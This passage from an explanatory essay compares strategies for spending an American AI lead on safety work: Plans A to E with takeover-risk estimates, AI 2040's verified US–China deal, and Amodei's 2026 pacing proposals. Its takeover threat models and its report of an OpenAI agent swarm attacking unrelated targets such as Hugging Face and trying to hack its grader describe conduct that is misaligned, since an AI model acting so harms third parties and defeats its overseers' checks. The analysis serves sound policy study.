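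- In Plan B the American government secures one to three years.
- In Plan C the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months.
- Plan D has almost no lead to spend. A small team inside a company does what it can with a little computing power, and tries to get the AI into a state where handing work over to it is plausibly safe.

There is also a Plan E, in which hardly anyone is trying.

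Greenblatt put the risk of an AI takeover at about 7 per cent under Plan A, 45 per cent under Plan D and 75 per cent under Plan E. These are one researcher's tentative judgements, not based on experiments or a record of past cases. Greenblatt has since raised the figure for Plan A to about 19 per cent and left Plan D at 45. On the revised figures, moving from Plan D to Plan A would cut the risk by somewhat over half, rather than by more than four-fifths.

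The AI Futures Project uses the same letters for its plans, but its version adds more about what the United States would do to other countries. Greenblatt co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others. The plans' nicknames can be confusing because they have changed. Marsh's guest post for the project, *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, used "burn the lead" for Plan B. By July 2026 the phrase referred to Plan C, as SmarterX's *The 90-Page Plan to Delay Superintelligent AI Until 2040* confirms, and Plan B was called "fight China".

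Eli Lifland, another of the authors, compared the plans in a supplement. The table lists Greenblatt's lead times beside Lifland's median estimates, which assume each plan begins in early 2029. The estimates come from Hamamoto (2026), in *What Is AI 2040?*, a guide for business readers. "Takeoff" means the time from AI that automates coding to AI that could take over the world. The last column gives the range of odds that five of the authors put on each plan happening.

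| Plan | Time for safety work (Greenblatt) | Length of takeoff (Lifland) | Chance of avoiding AI takeover (Lifland) | Chance of a great future (Lifland) | Odds of happening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified deal | About 10 years | About 6 years | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China | 1–3 years | 2–3 years | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C: leading company slows | 2–9 months | About 1.1 years | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
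| D: race | Almost none | About 1 year | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

Lifland told readers that he was "very much not confident" in the exact numbers, only in the conclusion that Plan A is much better than B, C or D. Among his co-authors, Kokotajlo and the lead author, Thomas Larsen, put the risk of takeover at roughly 70 per cent for the version of Plan C in the scenario, while Greenblatt put it at about 20. They still differed this much after a year of work on the same document, which shows that their estimates are personal judgements.

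The length of takeoff does not by itself explain the estimates in the table. Takeoff is only about a month longer under Plan C than under Plan D, yet the chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 15 percentage points. Going from C to the longer version of B adds nearly two years but only 10 points. Lifland seems to attribute most of Plan C's improvement to having a developer that cares about safety at all, and much less to the extra weeks. He also expects the amount of safety work to vary far more between plans than the length of takeoff does, from about 200 researcher-years under Plan D to about a million under Plan A.

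The two columns of chances also differ because Lifland thinks that, under every plan, people could avoid an AI takeover and still miss out on a great future. One way would be a dictator in command of an obedient AI, a danger that safety work on the AI does not address.

### What a pause costs

Suppose the leader is nine months ahead and stops improving its AI for six months while the follower keeps going. The leader then resumes with a three-month lead. If its lead was actually only three months to begin with, the follower catches up halfway through the pause and is three months ahead by the end.

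| True lead at the start | After a three-month pause | After a six-month pause |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 6 months ahead | 3 months ahead |
| 6 months | 3 months ahead | Level |
| 3 months | Level | 3 months behind |
| 1 month | 2 months behind | 5 months behind |

A leader that can't tell whether it is three or nine months ahead might plan around the average, six. Pausing for six months would leave it either three months ahead or three months behind. To be sure of not falling behind, it could pause for at most three months, which would leave six months unused if its lead were nine.

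If a project pauses and loses its lead, how dangerous this is depends on how careful the follower is. An equally careful follower will see the same warning signs when it reaches the dangerous level of AI and may stop too, but a careless one will be in front when caution matters most.

The leader can slow down over a longer period instead of pausing. A year at half speed uses up the same six months of lead as a six-month pause, and gives researchers longer to notice problems. The leader can also move computing power away from AI research and development. Kokotajlo told a US Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that, on some estimates, the leading labs use about half of their computing power for this work. He proposed cutting that to about 10 per cent, which would free the rest for customers and safety research.

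The example assumes that the follower's speed doesn't depend on what the leader does, but in practice followers copy leaders. The AI Futures Project argued in August 2026 that slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too, because there would be fewer advanced algorithms to leak and weaker American models to train on. This effect is limited, because a follower can keep copying the leader's existing work until it has caught up. If the leader pauses, the follower should therefore catch up easily but find it harder to move ahead.

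How long a company can pause for safety work without losing its lead depends on how far behind its nearest rival is, wherever that rival is. *AI 2027* starts with OpenBrain's competitors three to nine months behind. In a later variant, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two other American companies are only one month behind, because the real industry was closer to that at the start of 2026. Even if a company in this position led China by nine months, it couldn't use all of that lead for safety work, because its American competitors would catch up after a month. Only the government could make them pause too.

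### How to measure the gap with China

Any plan of this kind needs a good estimate of how far behind the nearest Chinese project is. The simplest method is to take a Chinese model, find the first American model that was about as good, and count the months between their releases. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched the o1 model OpenAI had released in December 2024. By that method the gap was about a month.

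Kokotajlo and his co-authors thought the real gap was wider than the one between release dates. OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, so it must have had a model as good as R1 some months before anyone outside the company could use it. A company deciding whether to pause needs to know what its rivals have developed internally, as well as what they have chosen to sell.

Secrecy can hide a Chinese lead just as well as an American one. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months while using them for research, and a Chinese developer could do the same. The measured gap also depends on the test, since a model trained to do well on popular benchmarks may match the leader on them but lag at long, untidy work. Estimates of the gap should therefore be ranges, and the worked example shows what can happen when the range is three to nine months.

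The size of a lead in months is also a poor guide to whether the lead is growing. In the scenario's August 2027, DeepCent is two months behind, but AI multiplies its research speed by 10 and OpenBrain's by 25, mainly because OpenBrain has twice as much computing power. If both sides had equal resources, the same two-month lead would be stable.

Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* proposes that frontier companies publish what they know about how far AI has automated their own research, so that outsiders can model and forecast it. This information would make governments less dependent on release dates. But Chinese developers would read the same reports, and American companies would learn nothing in return unless Chinese labs published too.

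By July 2026 the AI Futures Project was pessimistic about whether the winner of the race would have a large lead.

### Whether the leader would slow down

The AI Futures Project doubted just as much that the winner would slow down voluntarily. In its account of Plan C, an American president promises strong regulation and spends a year talking to chief executives and to China, but the talks fail because the United States won't let Chinese inspectors into its data centres. The leading company reluctantly pauses when its AI is about to take over all of the company's research. Its competitors catch up and China narrows the gap. The companies then tell the president that they can give a fifth of their computing power to safety and still outpace China, and the race starts again. The project calls Plan C better than Plan D "but still a bad plan".

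Each step in that story is a reasonable response to what a competitor has just done, and nobody breaks a promise. *AI 2027* has a similar moment at its branching point, when OpenBrain's chief executive suggests extra safety training and monitoring for Agent-4 so the company can continue at almost full speed.

Even a developer that plans to slow down later has a reason to move quickly now. Redwood Research's *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* recommends a strategy for a careful, hypothetical company called "Magma". Until AI speeds up its research more than about threefold, Magma should improve its AI aggressively and put most of its safety effort into preparation, such as extreme security and learning how to get useful safety research out of AI. Later, it might use automated help to keep improving its AI safely, join a long coordinated pause, or deliberately end its own ability to compete.

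Magma's plan to delay its slowdown makes sense if AI will soon do most safety research, because a month of slowdown would then produce far more safety research than a month today. But until the slowdown began, outsiders would see a company racing and couldn't tell whether it ever intended to stop. Karnofsky made this complaint about careful leaders in general. The problem is worse with Magma's plan, because the plan gives the company a respectable reason for each month of delay.

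The usual safety argument for export controls on chips and tighter security at American labs is that a longer lead would make it easier to slow down. Marsh accepts part of this argument, agreeing that the United States is ahead and that a bigger lead could let it devote a larger share of its resources to safety without losing first place. Marsh also thinks America is more likely than China to use the resulting power well.

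But Marsh is unsure whether measures that extend the lead do more good than harm, because of their effect on negotiations. A country is more likely to want a deal if it expects to lose the race than if it expects to win. If China is the reluctant party, a longer American lead could persuade it to negotiate. If the two countries are about equally willing, making the race safer for America could remove its reason to sign. The case for extending the lead is therefore strongest when someone has already decided to use it for safety work, since a government might otherwise just stay further ahead.

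### Plan B: sabotage to make the lead last

In Marsh's account of Plan B, the American government tries to get at least a year ahead, builds the most capable AI that people can still control, and uses the lead to have that AI do alignment research. The government works with any AI project willing to cooperate and extends its lead by sabotaging those that aren't, for example Chinese ones.

Sabotaging the follower reduces how much of its lead the leader loses during a pause. If the sabotage cuts the follower to half speed, a six-month pause uses up only three months of lead, and a leader that began nine months ahead is still six months ahead. If it stops the follower completely, the lead doesn't shrink for as long as the sabotage keeps working. But sabotage also gives the follower a reason to build its next data centre somewhere harder to reach, and to sabotage the leader in return.

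Marsh sees four ways out of such a contest:

1. The United States builds AI that gives it a decisive strategic advantage while staying under human control, and imposes its will on China and everyone else.
2. It hands control to superhuman AI sooner, before it knows whether that AI is aligned, since this could make a decisive advantage much easier to reach.
3. China realises what is happening and escalates, perhaps as far as a third world war.
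4. The two countries make a deal after all, later than they could have done.

A supporter of Plan B would hope for only the first, which repeats Aschenbrenner's plan and leaves the same question about nuclear weapons unanswered. Handing over early gives up the benefit that the lead was supposed to provide. A late deal would probably be worse than an early one, because both countries would by then have spent years making chips in secret and learning to distrust each other's claims.

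Even if the safety research succeeded and gave the United States a superintelligence it could trust, the rivalry with China would remain unresolved. China would be angry and would still have an AI programme, though a damaged one, and the United States would still have to decide what to do about it.

*AI 2040* tells the story in more detail. The president merges the big American labs into one project under presidential control and announces a coalition. Members get access to frontier AI, and outsiders become adversaries. Other countries ask how they can check that America is keeping its own rules, and get no good answer. Cyberattacks give way to physical sabotage. By 2031, advisers are pressing the president to choose between handing control to the AIs and escalating towards war.

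The authors have "complicated feelings" about this plan. Done well, it might allow a longer slowdown than Plan C. But they think the risk of war is high, and that a government could easily carry out the sabotage and skip the slowdown. The result would be all the dangers of an ordinary race, plus an early conflict and a president in charge of the only leading AI project. This objection is serious because people who care nothing about alignment would still want the sabotage, but in a government at war almost none of them would want the slowdown.

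Marsh adds that Plan B suits leaders who want to gather power. They can claim, perhaps correctly, that strategy requires them alone to have access to the best models and that openness would slow the country down.

Plan B resembles a pivotal act, since it holds back other projects to gain time for alignment research. Both rely on a limited AI, but Plan B calls for the strongest system that people can control rather than the weakest that could do the job. That leaves people much less margin for misjudging what they can control.

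Plan B can also begin without a powerful AI, using hackers and missiles that the United States already has. This makes it more practical than a pivotal act, but the sabotage can start long before anyone knows whether the AI will help with safety. The expected gain is only one to three years, and the sabotage has to succeed again each time China rebuilds in that period.

### "AI 2040": giving up the lead for a deal

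Marsh thinks the leader has three options as AI takes off: race and hand control to a superhuman AI, sabotage the followers, or make a deal with them. Marsh calls the first two terrible. *AI 2040* tries to describe the third at length. The AI Futures Project presented it as a recommendation, not a prediction, and subtitled it "The least bad plan we currently know of".

In the scenario, the United States proposes a joint slowdown in 2029, and China accepts. They start with a crude arrangement that both can verify. Chipmakers and owners of large data centres declare what they have sold and bought, analysts from many countries compare the lists, and each side inspects the other's sites. Within a year, each is confident that the other is hiding no more than about 1 per cent of its AI computing power. Meanwhile, all new training stops. Existing models keep running, and devices in the data centres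 verify that nobody is training new ones.

Research starts again in 2030, almost entirely in public. Both countries raise a shared ceiling on capability at the same pace. In 2035, when AI matches the best human experts in every field, they stop raising the ceiling. They then use those AIs, under guard, to work on alignment until it is safe to go on to superintelligence around 2040.

America gives up its lead by publishing the research. The plan is for dozens of companies in many countries to catch up with the frontier, so that no small group can use a secret AI to seize power. America keeps some advantage in hardware. The parties agree to give the United States 35 per cent of computing power and robots, China 20 per cent and the rest of the world 45 per cent.

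Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* why China might agree. China's leaders share the fear of losing control of AI, and they are losing the race, so an enforced tie would improve their position. Neither side would have to trust the other, because new chips come from a few factories and existing ones are mostly in enormous data centres that are hard to hide.

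The deal also needs a penalty for breaking it. America would build its new data centres in Mongolia and China would build its own in Canada, where the rival can reach them most easily. If the agreement collapsed, each side could destroy or seize the other's machines. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi describes this as a version of MAIM (Mutual Assured AI Malfunction). It is a gentler version, since the targets are chosen in advance and both sides know the rules.

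The authors don't want the slowdown to last too long. Alexander notes that the arms control treaties between America and Russia held for a few decades before they lapsed, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. He also reports the AI Futures Project's estimates that about 1.5 per cent of existing chips would escape tracking, and that a secret project using them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. Cheating would get easier every year as chips and algorithms improved.

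For this reason the authors prefer Plan A to Plan S, an indefinite halt to frontier development. They are sympathetic to a halt and say it might be better, but they expect it to collapse within about a decade, having produced less safety research than Plan A would.

Unlike most plans in this field, Plan A has a stated ending. Once people are very confident that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say on matters such as nuclear weapons, while human governments keep control of everyday policy. The handover is irreversible, because by then humans could no longer shut all the AIs down.

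### Criticisms of "AI 2040"

The economic forecasts drew the sharpest criticism, according to Hamamoto. In the scenario, real GDP grows by about 50 per cent in 2032 alone, and James Pethokoukis of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, seriously doubted that any realistic scenario could include such a year. The case for a slowdown doesn't depend on growth that fast, but it does depend on the two governments agreeing. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that two countries with the same fear can still be unable to reach a deal, because they disagree about who keeps the technological lead, who sets the limits and who inspects sites linked to the military. Plan A avoids this problem by giving China much of what it would want. Friedman also objects that a scenario meant to test a policy can't simply assume the political change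 the policy depends on.

The authors partly concede this, since they put the odds of Plan A happening at 3 to 15 per cent. An unlikely plan can still be worth recommending. But Friedman is right that the scenario assumes America acts wisely. The authors examine only whether China would respond as described.

A reader on the AI Futures Project's blog described Plan A as America using up its lead to give the world several years of alignment research, knowing that China will cheat in small ways and eventually leave the deal. The authors had put a secret Chinese project's chance of victory below 10 per cent, too low to make the project worth trying. The reader replied that China would gain from the deal even if its secret project failed, because the deal slows America down.

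That makes China more likely to sign but gives it less reason to stay. Once open research has helped Chinese companies catch up, they will have most of what the deal offers them. If the agreement then breaks down, America will have no lead left to spend on safety work. Dozens of evenly matched projects would then race each other, which is the most dangerous situation in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. The authors would answer that the world would have done years of safety research by then, and that the data centres in Canada and Mongolia would not survive the breakdown. Whether that is enough depends on how early the deal fails.

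Another difficulty with open research is that it can help secret projects. In the *AI 2040* scenario, researchers look likely to discover how to make AI learn continually from small amounts of data. Because the work is open, the world debates the danger in public, but any secret project can also see the work, and the discovery would be "a huge gift" to it.

In a discussion of the AI Futures Project's release, one reader argued that regulating data centres won't prevent extinction if researchers are free to publish an algorithm that makes AI superhuman on modest hardware, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading advanced knowledge. Another participant pointed out that Plan A does try to slow progress in algorithms. Someone else warned that secrecy would leave the public less able to judge the risks. Another asked what would happen if only the American and Chinese governments knew of a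 very efficient algorithm, since each could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing.

A commenter on the project's announcement suggested that the American government might take over the AI companies, a possibility the scenario leaves out. A president who believed in superintelligence enough to strike a deal with China over it would be unlikely to leave it in private hands. If so, the "dozens of companies" that are supposed to prevent a concentration of power might never exist.

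The AI Futures Project has moved away from putting the treaty first. In August 2026 it suggested that the United States might begin with rules for its own labs and extend them abroad later. Its tentative options included a temporary pause on improving frontier models, a minimum share of computing power for safety work, and a rule that labs may automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. The last option again depends on the size of the American lead, because if Chinese developers were less than nine months behind, they could automate their research with better models than American labs were allowed to use.

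## How frontier labs combine a lead over China with calls to slow down

In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei called on AI companies to slow, but not halt, the growth of their models' capabilities so that safety work can catch up. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed him within two days. In the same essay, he asked the American government to keep advanced chips from China. He had been asking for that since January 2025, but the call for a slowdown was new.

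### From DeepSeek to "The Adolescence of Technology"

Amodei wrote his January 2025 essay in response to DeepSeek's R1 model. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would take millions of chips to build, and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. If China got the chips, both China and America would have such AI. He doubted that the two would stay evenly matched, because China could put more of its talent and industry into military uses. If China didn't get the chips, only America and its allies would have the AI, at least for a time, and they might make a temporary lead permanent by using AI to build better AI. When he proposed the "entente" three months earlier, he had expected the use of AI to build better AI to matter less than people imagined.

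He added that he didn't want to deny China the benefits of AI for science and medicine, only to keep it from military dominance.

Amodei disagreed with the many investors who took DeepSeek's low costs as a sign that chips mattered less than they had thought. In ChinaTalk's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, an interview from February 2025, he estimated that the cost of a given level of ability had been falling about fourfold a year, and he placed DeepSeek on that curve. He expected companies to spend far more on stronger models, so they would need as many chips as before.

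Later that year, in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Anthropic's head of national security policy called hardware America's advantage "for the next several years". He thought the question was how long America could control the technology before China learned to make it.

In January 2026, Amodei published *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He thought China was the country most likely to overtake the United States, and wrote that "AI-enabled authoritarianism terrifies me." Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes his warning that the next tier of risk is AI companies themselves, since they run the data centres, train the best models and could influence tens or hundreds of millions of users.

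At that point Amodei didn't think anyone could stop AI or slow it much. *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA* (Puel, 2026) summarises his reasoning as the belief that if democracies slowed down, autocracies would carry on. He did think a slight moderation was possible if democracies withheld chips from autocracies for a few years and used that time to build more carefully. This was already a version of "burning the lead", though he didn't commit his company to spending a specific amount of it. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger thezvi agreed with him about export controls but read the essay as a commitment to racing, and thought its adversarial view of China was unlikely to lead to good outcomes.

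### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026) gave the company's fullest account of the lead it wanted over China. The company expected transformative AI by 2028 and described two scenarios for that year. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the gap is growing. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, China's hackers use AI that is nearly the best in the world, and Chinese companies sell cheap, adequate models and data centres across the developing world.

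Anthropic estimated that American models were at least several months ahead when it wrote the paper. It expected chips to widen the gap, citing an analysis in which Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, produces 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. According to Anthropic, Chinese labs had kept up partly through their own talent and partly through smuggled chips, chips rented in foreign data centres, and distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers. The company recommended three policies:

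- The government should stop chip smuggling, close off Chinese labs' access to advanced chips in foreign data centres, and tighten controls on chipmaking machines. American law covered the sale of a chip but not its use from a distance.
- Congress and the administration should punish distillation by Chinese labs and help American labs detect it.
- The government should promote exports of American AI, so that Chinese suppliers don't win those markets first.

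Like Aschenbrenner, Anthropic expected that using AI to develop AI would widen the lead over China. Aschenbrenner had predicted a sudden burst of progress, while Anthropic thought an advantage in chips would compound into a "durable lead".

The paper's best example of how a lead can help is Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into attacks. Anthropic gave it to selected partners in April 2026. With its help, Firefox's developers fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese lab had built such a model first, China's government could have used it to break into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws. A lead of a few months is enough for this purpose, because defenders only have to finish their repairs before attackers get a similar model.

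Anthropic also argued that a close race makes companies and governments careless about safety. It reported that by 2025 only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results. When American government testers used a common jailbreaking technique, one DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

A longer lead over China would not stop American companies from rushing to beat one another, though. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* points out that in 2025 OpenAI changed its safety rules so that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them. That competitor could be another American company.

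It is harder to accept Anthropic's claim that the prospects for working with China on safety are "best when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage". As Marsh noted, a losing country has more reason to want a deal. But the law professor Peter Salib argued in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't accept a pacing agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. If he is right, a large lead helps only if the US is willing to bargain some of it away, which Anthropic doesn't propose in its paper.

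Anthropic rejects the word "race" because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It expects a continuing contest in which either democracies or authoritarian governments shape the rules for AI.

The paper covers in detail only the first of the four steps in a complete plan, gaining a lead. It touches on the second by calling an overwhelming American advantage a "powerful deterrent to aggression", but it doesn't claim that the advantage could disarm China. Its policies would slow Chinese labs without stopping them, and Anthropic doesn't explain what should happen if one of those labs builds something dangerous in 2029. Anthropic also names no condition for ending the restrictions, and the contest has no finish line that could serve as an end point.

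In the paper's better scenario, American labs keep releasing much stronger models while their lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules for AI. The paper doesn't propose that American companies slow down once they are far enough ahead.

### The coalition of June 2026

A month later, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei returned to the idea behind the entente, a coalition of democracies that denies chips to its adversaries, and added terms of membership. Members would defend one another with AI-run drones and cyberdefences, and would have to renounce AI-powered repression. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. If some repressive governments stayed out, the coalition would be well placed to "contain and outcompete" them.

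Amodei was far more definite than Anthropic's paper about how much power a lead could bring. He said a country with powerful AI facing a country three years behind would be like Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. More than 400 years separate those two armies, so AI would have to speed up military progress about 130 times for a three-year lead to match that gap. At that speed, a three-month lead would equal more than 30 years of ordinary progress, which Kokotajlo thought in 2019 would have been enough to conquer the world. Either the comparison is very loose, or Amodei expects that a much shorter lead than the one Anthropic wanted in May would be decisive.

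In the same essay, Amodei called for strict rules at home. Outside testers would examine the most powerful models for four dangers, including loss of control, and the government could block a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an unsafe aircraft. Coalition members would coordinate their rules. To influence countries outside the coalition, he proposed only denying them chips and offering them the benefits of joining. An adversary that built dangerous AI with its own chips would not face the tests, and Amodei did not threaten it with force.

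### What changed Amodei's mind

AI employees asked for a slowdown before Amodei published his plan. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major developers signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research, according to amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. IFP counted more than 1,300 employees among the signatories. Dossier's *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty* reports that they included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Dossier objected that nobody could inspect Chinese labs, so an agreement would in practice slow down only the United States.

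In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), one of Amodei's two reasons for going further was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors at Anthropic and elsewhere.

Amodei's other reason was an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents launched cyberattacks on targets unrelated to their task, including Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Individual agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system grading it. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He pointed out that Anthropic had seen similar but less severe incidents.

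Amodei still thought that the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. The models of 2026 could deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers could learn from them how such behaviour arises. He believed that an extra year or two of this work, before AI reached critical levels of capability, could greatly reduce the danger.

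His plan has three stages, which don't have to happen strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this at once, whatever its competitors did.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need the government's help, because competition law can forbid rivals to make such agreements.
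3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, above all China. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of possible agreement, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

One of these levels, which Amodei modelled on the Cold War's SALT arms talks, would set a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. The New Indian Express objects that satellites could count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. The nuclear test ban of 1963 left out underground tests because nobody could detect them reliably from a distance. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt that satellites would be enough, but it is a weaker objection to the kind of deal that *AI 2040* describes, with inspectors and monitoring devices inside the data centres.

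Amodei argued in an essay that if China doesn't slow down, American companies could slow down only by the amount of their lead, since otherwise projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Those projects might then lose control of their AI, or keep control of it and dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and discusses this part of the essay.

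Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that Amodei asked the American government to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to foreign data centres. He also wanted stronger protection against the theft and distillation of American models. Anthropic had recommended most of these measures in May.

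### How much time a lead can buy

Pacing depends on the lead that Amodei had already been trying to secure. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts the best Chinese models about six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. If only American companies slow down, they can gain at most that much time without falling behind, which is about half the shortest delay Amodei hoped for. Gaining one to two years would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, the lead Anthropic asked for in May.

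The September essay gives the lead a use that Anthropic's paper had left out.

| Text | Lead over China | Main use of the lead | Treatment of China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essay on DeepSeek, January 2025 | Enough to keep powerful AI from China, at least for a time | Prevent Chinese military dominance | Withhold chips |
| *2028*, May 2026 | 12–24 months | Set global rules and deter aggression | Withhold chips and models, and hold safety talks |
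| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 | No figure | Build and defend a coalition | Withhold chips until it meets the coalition's standards |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 | At least as long as the slowdown | Gain time for safety work | Withhold chips, and seek agreements |

The six-and-a-half-month limit may be too strict if, as the AI Futures Project argued, slowing American labs would slow Chinese ones too. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, from December 2026, estimates that Chinese labs are six or seven months behind but would be 13 or 14 months behind if they couldn't follow American labs so closely. If that is right, American labs could slow down by more than six or seven months before a Chinese lab overtook them. How much more depends on how fast Chinese labs can progress without American labs to follow.

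ChinaTalk also distinguishes two kinds of slowdown. Limits on computing power or on automated AI research would use up much of the American lead, though probably not all of it. Holding finished models back for longer would use up less of it, because Chinese labs would have to wait just as long for new models to learn from. But that wouldn't address Amodei's first worry, since AI could keep improving itself inside the American labs.

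The United States can slow down and still widen its lead if chip controls slow China more than pacing slows America, though several critics thought the two goals contradictory. The New Indian Express applies a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, in which a leader that pauses can tempt a follower to sprint. The follower stops sprinting when it becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, but a shortage of chips doesn't stop it. By the newspaper's count, Amodei gave chips three paragraphs and the sharing of incident data with China one sentence. On that model, his priorities were backwards, because information about accidents might frighten Chinese leaders more than it helped their labs.

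### Support from other labs and opposition in Washington

Sam Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support.

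Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, reports that Altman thought one person or company gaining too much power was as dangerous as losing control of AI. Fear of such concentrated power had led OpenAI's founders to start the company, and a lead over China does not reduce that danger.

President Trump rejected calls for his administration to slow AI down, describing them as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). He also asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. When Trump remarked that "whoever wins AI wins," Altman joked in reply, "But you could win the Nobel Peace Prize, tho." Alberto, who quotes the exchange in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, expected the slowdown to fail because neither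 government wanted it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted AI labs to be accountable for what they created but put staying ahead of China first. If China led in AI, he said, "nothing else would matter." In his essay, Amodei had cited Bessent as someone who shared his fear of a Chinese lead, but the two disagreed about how much of its own lead the US should give up to slow down. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said the US could not have a moratorium without losing its edge, and thought AI companies could regulate themselves.

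David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, had argued that America was only six to nine months ahead and that "every month counts". He replied to the calls for pacing by raising product liability, which makes companies pay for harm their products cause. ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* discusses whether that would be enough. Liability can punish a company after an accident, but it is less useful against a catastrophe so large that the company couldn't pay for it or nobody was left to sue.

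80,000 Hours starts from almost the same estimate of America's lead as Sacks but reaches a different conclusion. It notes that America has about 16 times China's AI computing power and that Chinese labs keep up only with American help. On this view, America can make time for safety by cutting off that help, without having to race for every month of lead.

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the export controls a failure that had spurred Chinese companies to develop their own chips. His objection would undermine that approach, though he has an obvious interest in selling chips to China. Anthropic replied in a paper a year later that China had launched its main chip programmes years before the controls, and that there was little evidence those programmes would catch up. Huang may still be right about the long run, but Amodei needs the controls to work for only a few years.

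Other critics thought even a limited slowdown was a mistake. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump. In *America First*, by contrast, mtslive asked whether the United States, as the only country able to produce a frontier model, could control the pace of AI without anyone else's agreement.

### Beijing's reply

The Chinese government and state media paid more attention to the chip controls than to the slowdown. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that America wanted technological hegemony, although the essay's author was a company executive whom Trump had just rebuffed. The state-run Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook".

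Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator quoted in the Global Times, objected that Amodei admitted he would need China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead. The Russian state outlet Sputnik reported similar criticism in *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Amodei's proposals would hurt his competitors, but he had made the same argument about China before those models were a serious commercial threat.

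Qi (2026), in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, reported that Chinese experts thought both American camps wanted to contain China and differed only in method. The experts were largely right about chips, but Amodei, unlike the Speaker of the House, also wanted binding limits on American companies.

Chinese officials did not dismiss the danger itself. In an essay published the day after Amodei's, Chen Yixin, the head of the Ministry of State Security, warned that American AI could find software flaws on a large scale, which threatened China's critical infrastructure. Anthropic uses Mythos to make the same argument about the threat Chinese AI poses to the United States.

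China Daily, another state newspaper, mocked the American labs' proposed coordination as a club that had drafted its rules before announcing the guest list. But it welcomed a planned dialogue between the two governments on AI safety and supported cooperation "where neither can manage the consequences alone", as Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development* reports.

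### What other labs have published about the lead

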